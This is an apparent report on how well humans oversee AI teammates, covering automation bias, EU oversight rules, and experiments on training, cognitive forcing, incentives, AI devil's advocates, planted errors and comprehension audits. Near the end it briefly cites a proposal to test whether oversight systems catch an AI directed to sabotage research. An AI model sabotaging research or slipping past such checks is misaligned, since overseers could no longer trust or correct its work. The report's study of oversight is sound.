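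The analysis also discusses how hard a duty to enable awareness would be to enforce. Even if a court could establish that an overseer knew about automation bias, that knowledge might not have changed what the overseer did. The students in the 1999 flight simulation knew that their aid could be wrong, yet followed most of its false instructions. In the experiment with crews, training about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions people followed, but not the number of unannounced problems they missed. Awareness may help people question an AI's recommendation without helping them notice problems the AI fails to mention.

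Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because two people looking at a match together might do no better than the crews in the simulator. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

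### Can required review give false assurance?

A more fundamental objection is that laws like this can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make faulty algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them.

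In this argument, the harm comes from decisions that people make because they trust the review. Suppose an agency would use an AI without human review only if at most 2% of its decisions were flawed. With a reviewer, the agency feels safe accepting an AI that gets 5% wrong. The reviewer catches half of the flawed decisions, but the public is still left with 25 per 1,000, compared with at most 20 if the agency had insisted on the better AI and had no reviewer.

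Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval.

One reply is that imperfect review can still be much better than none. The recent experiments in which people reviewed an AI's mistakes partly support both sides. The Greek teachers only partly corrected the AI's harsh mark, and managers in firms that list AI missed most of the errors in ALEX-3's documents. An organisation would be badly mistaken to assume its reviewers catch nearly everything, but if it removed them, the errors they do catch would get through too.

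Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct work, which neither of those results measures. In the bone-fracture experiment, laypeople accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice. About a third of the advice was wrong, so someone who followed all of it would have been right about 67% of the time. These acceptance rates imply that the laypeople were right roughly 79% of the time.

Now suppose they kept the same habits with an AI that was right 95% of the time:

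0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.74 ≈ 0.82

They would be right only about 82% of the time, and their oversight would make a good system considerably worse. Oversight would neither help nor hurt an AI that is right about 80% of the time. People would probably learn to defer more to a better AI, and radiologists would be better than laypeople at spotting its mistakes. But the example supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency that tests only the AI can't tell whether a reviewer improves its decisions.

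A different reply is that catching errors is only part of an overseer's job. A person can also hear an appeal or consider circumstances that the system doesn't record. Bank staff in *From Tool to Agent* described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The staff thought the automated decision missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. Someone with the authority to override the decision might have helped these customers, even if that person rarely spotted ordinary errors.

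But the staff did not have that authority. One banker said of the automated loan decisions, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, where people remain answerable for decisions the AI now makes. A customer who sees a person across the desk may assume that person reviewed the decision, which is close to the false assurance Green describes.

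### When the AI assigns the work

When an AI assigns work, its output usually takes effect unless somebody objects, whereas a draft budget has no effect until a manager signs it. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used AI at work, including five whose systems scheduled shifts, allocated resources or recommended decisions such as whom to hire. These people needed no reason to follow the AI, but they had to justify doing anything else.

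A recruiting director said colleagues usually accept the AI's recommendation unless they have a very strong reason not to, because "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." At a restaurant or café chain, someone came in once a week to check that staff were following the scheduling system.

Suppose a recruiter needs an hour to explain a disagreement to the team, and avoiding a bad recommendation saves the firm ten hours. The firm would want the recruiter to object whenever the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But the recruiter spends the hour, while most of the savings go to other people. The recruiter may therefore keep quiet even when fairly sure the AI is wrong, although the firm's policy lets anyone override it.

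People can also resist an AI without openly challenging it. One crew member at the chain said that staff follow the system for a while after someone nags them, then go back to what they prefer. Nobody learns what is wrong with the schedule, so it doesn't improve. Ignoring the AI can also affect other workers. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignore its output break "everything for everyone else". When many people's tasks depend on one plan, some of the disruption from deviating is real and not just bureaucratic.

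Some faults show only across many instructions. The same crew member wondered why one colleague was always assigned to the bar and guessed that the system was ranking people by speed. Nothing is wrong with any one shift at the bar, so to challenge the pattern, staff would need to see several weeks of assignments and know how the system made them. An approver who checks one output at a time would have the same difficulty with an AI that slightly underestimated every department's travel costs.

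People also have to explain themselves when they ignore a human manager's schedule, and the interviews did not measure whether they challenge an AI less. Some of the systems were conventional scheduling software, which people would not see as a colleague. But several of the workers' complaints were about losing contact with people. Before the AI took over part of the manager's job, workers could ask the manager for a reason or negotiate an exception. Afterward, they had fewer of these conversations.

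### Taking part is different from checking

Oversight is especially important at AI companies because AI now writes much of the code they use to build its successors. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

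Involvement of this kind is good evidence that the AI isn't working alone, but much weaker evidence that anyone is catching its mistakes. An engineer can steer a change by asking for a feature, choosing between two designs and telling the AI to make the code faster, without reading the result. If people steer 88 out of 100 code changes, the involvement figure is 88% whether they carefully read all 100 or only 20.

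Steering may even make some errors harder to see. The engineer who requested a change knows what it was meant to do, which helps them spot a misunderstanding. But if the request itself was mistaken, the code may do exactly what the engineer asked, and someone else would have to question the request.

According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google announced in April that AI generated three quarters of its new code, which engineers must approve in a separate step. This provides some of the missing oversight, since an engineer has to accept the code even if nobody steered it. But an approval rate wouldn't show how many of the code's faults the engineers catch.

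### Some AIs need a different kind of checking

How much people should challenge an AI teammate also depends on which AI it is. A human analyst who can't find a figure will often leave a gap or ask someone. AI models differ widely in whether they do the same or invent a figure.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 59% of these cases. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

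Suppose an AI drafting a long report lacks 100 of the facts it needs. If it guessed at the highest of these rates, it would invent 59 of them and leave 41 visible gaps, and a reviewer would have to search for errors that look like everything else on the page. At the lowest rate, it would invent four and leave 96 gaps, so the reviewer would mostly have to fill in gaps.

The answers of a model that rarely guesses don't necessarily need less checking. The guessing rate covers only the questions the model can't answer correctly, so it doesn't show how many it can. If one model can correctly answer 90 of every 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, and another can correctly answer 50 and guesses on 11% of the rest, each gives about six wrong answers. But the first answers about 96 questions and the second only about 55, so about 6% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 10%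 of the second's.

These rates also come from a test of general knowledge, and an AI with access to the firm's ledger may guess less often, or differently, when it prepares a budget. A manager would learn more from a sample of the AI's past drafts. If the firm later switches models but keeps the AI's name on the organisation chart, the manager may keep checking for the old model's mistakes.

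## What makes people question an AI teammate more accurately?

A useful remedy has to make people reject more of an AI's wrong output without rejecting more of its correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this goal as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. If a firm simply told managers to trust its AI less, they would probably catch more errors, but they would also send back more good work.

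### Why suspicion isn't enough

Suppose an AI teammate writes 1,000 drafts, and 100 of them contain a serious flaw. The invented figures below compare managers' usual decisions with those they make after either a stern warning about AI or training to recognize the AI's mistakes.

| | Usual review | After the warning | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts rejected (out of 100) | 40 | 60 | 60 |
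| Sound drafts rejected (out of 900) | 45 | 135 | 45 |
| Correct decisions (out of 1,000) | 895 | 825 | 915 |

The warning and the training help managers catch the same number of flawed drafts, but managers make 70 fewer correct decisions after the warning than before it. They catch 20 more flawed drafts but also reject 90 more sound ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if letting a flawed draft through does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. A hospital might accept that trade-off for drug doses, but a finance department probably wouldn't for travel budgets.

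This test requires counting rejections of wrong advice separately from rejections of correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls the first kind corrective overrides and the second kind detrimental overrides.

### Training and warnings

The easiest remedy is to teach people how an AI works and where it fails, in the hope that they will know when to check its answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Some read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, and half of the advice was wrong.

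Students who read the full lesson accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also ignored 37% of the correct advice, compared with 19% in the control group, and that difference was statistically significant. If these rates held with an AI that was right 90% of the time, students would handle about 62% of its advice correctly after the lesson, compared with 77% without it.

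The sample was too small to rule out that the lesson helped students resist wrong advice. A rough 95% interval for its effect runs from 27 percentage points less acceptance of wrong advice to 13 points more. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance, and one of those texts also reduced underreliance.

Telling people to slow down may not help much either. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted less of the wrong advice, but also less of the correct advice. Even when students rejected wrong advice, they chose the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing among the four remaining options.

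Telling people directly to be sceptical has worked no better. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 French pupils, most aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. For each problem, the researchers suggested a prompt that either contained the necessary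 details or left some out.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, while the other pupils accepted 67%. Workshop pupils accepted 74% of the complete prompts and the others accepted 79%, which was not a reliable difference. After using an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

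This looks like the selective kind of challenge that employers need, but the evidence has gaps. The school assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The analysis also found no significant evidence that the workshop affected incomplete prompts more than complete ones (p = 0.228). Neither experiment showed an effect lasting longer than the two days in France. In Estonia, the students began the puzzles straight after a lesson that took about four minutes to read.

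### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who sees an AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. The best-known test of them, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), analysed the choices of 199 people who were trying to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals while keeping the flavour. They had to pick an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it.

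A simulated AI suggested an ingredient swap for each meal, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were assigned to cognitive forcing, which meant they had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time under cognitive forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, though people without any AI managed 49%. Across all meals, cognitive forcing barely changed the share of correct ingredients (57%, against 56% when the suggestion appeared immediately). These averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, so people probably lost about as much by rejecting good advice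 as they gained by catching errors.

Cognitive forcing also made the system seem more complex. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would keep thinking for themselves once the novelty wore off.

A manager could use the same idea by writing down a rough travel figure before opening the AI's budget, which might take a minute. Doing this for every line would mean preparing the budget twice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a lighter version for long documents. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both and some did neither.

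People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. They did significantly better than people who answered what-if questions about changed steps, but not significantly better than people who did neither exercise. So an employer could add a round of questions without reducing the number of flawed drafts people accept. The employer couldn't find this out by asking participants what helped, because they rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the group that answered only those questions accepted the most flawed drafts.

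The paper's two analyses of accuracy contradict each other. In the raw figures, people who examined the assumptions were the most accurate, but in a statistical model they had lower odds of being accurate than people who did neither exercise (p = 0.002). The difference between tasks with and without errors is also reversed in the model, so the model may have predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, examining the assumptions did help. The sessions lasted about an hour, and participants were not tested again later.

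### Accountability and pay

Another approach is to give reviewers a stronger reason to be right. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found no significant effect from making professional pilots accountable, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their decisions.

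Accuracy also depends on which mistakes people have to answer for. A manager whose boss complains only about missed errors can stay safe by rejecting everything the AI produces. To encourage accurate questioning, the boss must also hold the manager responsible for rejecting good work.

Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them could win £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. It averaged only 7.5 pence per person, so a larger bonus might have worked, but it still wouldn't have given people knowledge they lacked. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

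Beck and colleagues also made some participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work discouraged them from rejecting both wrong and correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement than without it in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but no different after statistical adjustment. An employer who cares most about missed errors should therefore let reviewers flag a problem without having to fix it.

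Shaw and Nave (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 450 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. On six of the puzzles, participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to sometimes give the wrong answer. One group earned $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

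Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with pay and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed 92% of its correct answers, compared with 88%. They therefore questioned the chatbot more accurately, although they still accepted most of its wrong answers. On the puzzle without a chatbot, 64% of people with pay and feedback were right, compared with 42% of the others. They may have thought harder about everything, not just the chatbot's answers, which would be just as useful to an employer.

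Shaw and Nave gave the same people both money and feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which the AI was usually wrong. Monetary incentives raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. Feedback may therefore explain much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

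The prizes for correct answers cost at most $1.40 per person, plus the lottery. Feedback would be harder to provide at work, because a manager might not discover that a travel budget was wrong until months after signing it. The experiment also doesn't show that the improvement lasted beyond the seven puzzles.

### Arranging for someone to disagree

A single ally made Asch's students much more willing to contradict the group. A team could try to provide one by asking a member to argue against the AI's draft, but listeners can dismiss objections from someone who would have objected to any draft. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than one who played devil's advocate.

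The same problem could affect an AI devil's advocate, but a team can use one at every meeting without risking anyone's career. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) tested the idea by giving groups an AI's recommendation and having a language model argue against either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed some potential to help groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without making the work feel much harder.

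A devil's advocate that opposes every recommendation argues against the good ones too. It improves decisions only if the group can tell strong objections from weak ones, so it could have the same effect as a general warning.

The newest group trial is larger but addresses the question less directly. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members had to combine what they each knew to find the best candidate for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, an AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and raised alternatives when people agreed too quickly. It messaged each member privately in some of these groups and everyone together in others.

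Both versions raised the share of groups that chose correctly from 33% to 57%. Groups exchanged about as many messages with the AI as without it. But the researchers tested the summaries, encouragement and devil's advocacy together, so the effect of the devil's advocacy alone is unknown. People were also questioning their own consensus rather than an AI teammate's recommendation.

The result is harder to interpret because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were more likely to vote unanimously and sent nearly 60% more messages of agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member when the other two already had the right answer. Each group made only one decision, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last.

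AI dissent can also support people who already disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate joined groups with a junior member. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members described the AI's influence on decisions as subtle, and one thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same.

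### Planting errors and telling people what they missed

Experimenters measure vigilance by planting errors, and a firm could do the same in its AI's drafts. This would also help managers learn how often their AI is wrong, which they rarely know.

Suppose a department plants 20 errors in a month's drafts, and managers find 12 of them along with 30 real errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, managers catch about 60% of both, so the drafts contained about 50 real errors and managers missed about 20. This estimate is rough because, with 12 catches out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would mean managers missed between about 8 and 48 real errors. The department should also count how many correct passages managers flag, or it will reward people who flag everything.

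Planted errors could improve checking as well as measure it, but probably not by themselves. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all wrong for some participants and all right for others. Both groups checked the next seven about equally well. But nobody told participants during the task which figures were wrong, so those who missed an error couldn't learn from it.

A firm that plants an error already knows the answer, so it can tell the manager the same day whether they caught it. Shaw and Nave gave their participants this kind of immediate feedback, which is rare in ordinary office work. Combining planted errors with prompt feedback is promising, but their experiment used puzzles and is far from a test of this approach in an office.

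Planting errors creates extra work. Someone has to invent believable ones, managers have to spend time on them, and someone has to remove any that managers miss before anybody uses the draft. If the planted errors are all wrong totals, managers may also become good at finding wrong totals while overlooking a mistaken assumption. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI companies to test whether oversight systems would catch an AI that someone had directed to sabotage research. That proposal is mainly about automated checks, not human reviewers.

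### Auditing what approvers understand

Planted errors show whether people notice mistakes, but not whether they understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues found in GitHub data that review comments were falling behind the volume of code. They propose comprehension audits to test people's understanding directly at companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI.

An independent auditor would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The auditor would then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of, for example, 90 minutes, where they would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display files, but not to produce their answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had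 fixed the problem. Failing would not count against them in performance reviews, so they would have less reason to hide what they didn't know.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If they chose work at random and could recognise every failure, the chance of finding at least one would be:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

If people would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If they would fail on only 5%, it would take 90 audits. Less skilled auditors who recognised only half of the failures would need 35 audits instead of 17 at the higher failure rate.

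Seventeen 90-minute meetings take about 26 hours, multiplied by the number of people in each meeting, plus the auditors' preparation time. A finance department could try asking a manager to explain three lines of an approved budget without opening the AI's notes, which would take much less time.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real-world experience with comprehension audits and call for a small trial. Whether audits reduce errors, and how long any effect would last, is therefore unknown. They expect staff who know they may be audited to feel more accountable and so check more, but imposed accountability had no significant effect on the pilots.

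Understanding is also different from vigilance, since an engineer might explain a system's design perfectly and still miss a wrong number on line 400. A team could also pass if at least one member could answer each question, even if the person who approved the work could not.

### Dropping the job title and naming a person

Most of these remedies have been tried on chatbots and other AI tools, not on an AI that people regard as a colleague. If presenting the AI as an employee makes people check its work less well, a firm could remove its name and job title and take it off the organisation chart. This would take minutes and wouldn't slow reviews.

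The experiment with ALEX-3 offers limited support, because the label weakened checking only in a small subgroup of managers. The experiment also compared two descriptions of an AI the managers had never worked with. There seems to be no test of whether people check an AI's work better after their firm removes a name and title it has had for months, and staff may keep using the old name anyway.

Firms could also name a person responsible for each agent. Software developers say they want someone to answer questions about AI-written code, but there seems to be no experiment on whether naming that person helps reviewers catch errors. It might even make reviewers less careful, because they may assume the named colleague has already checked the agent's work, much as people may relax when they know there is a second reviewer. To find out, a firm could name a responsible person for a random half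 of its agents and plant the same errors in the work of both halves.
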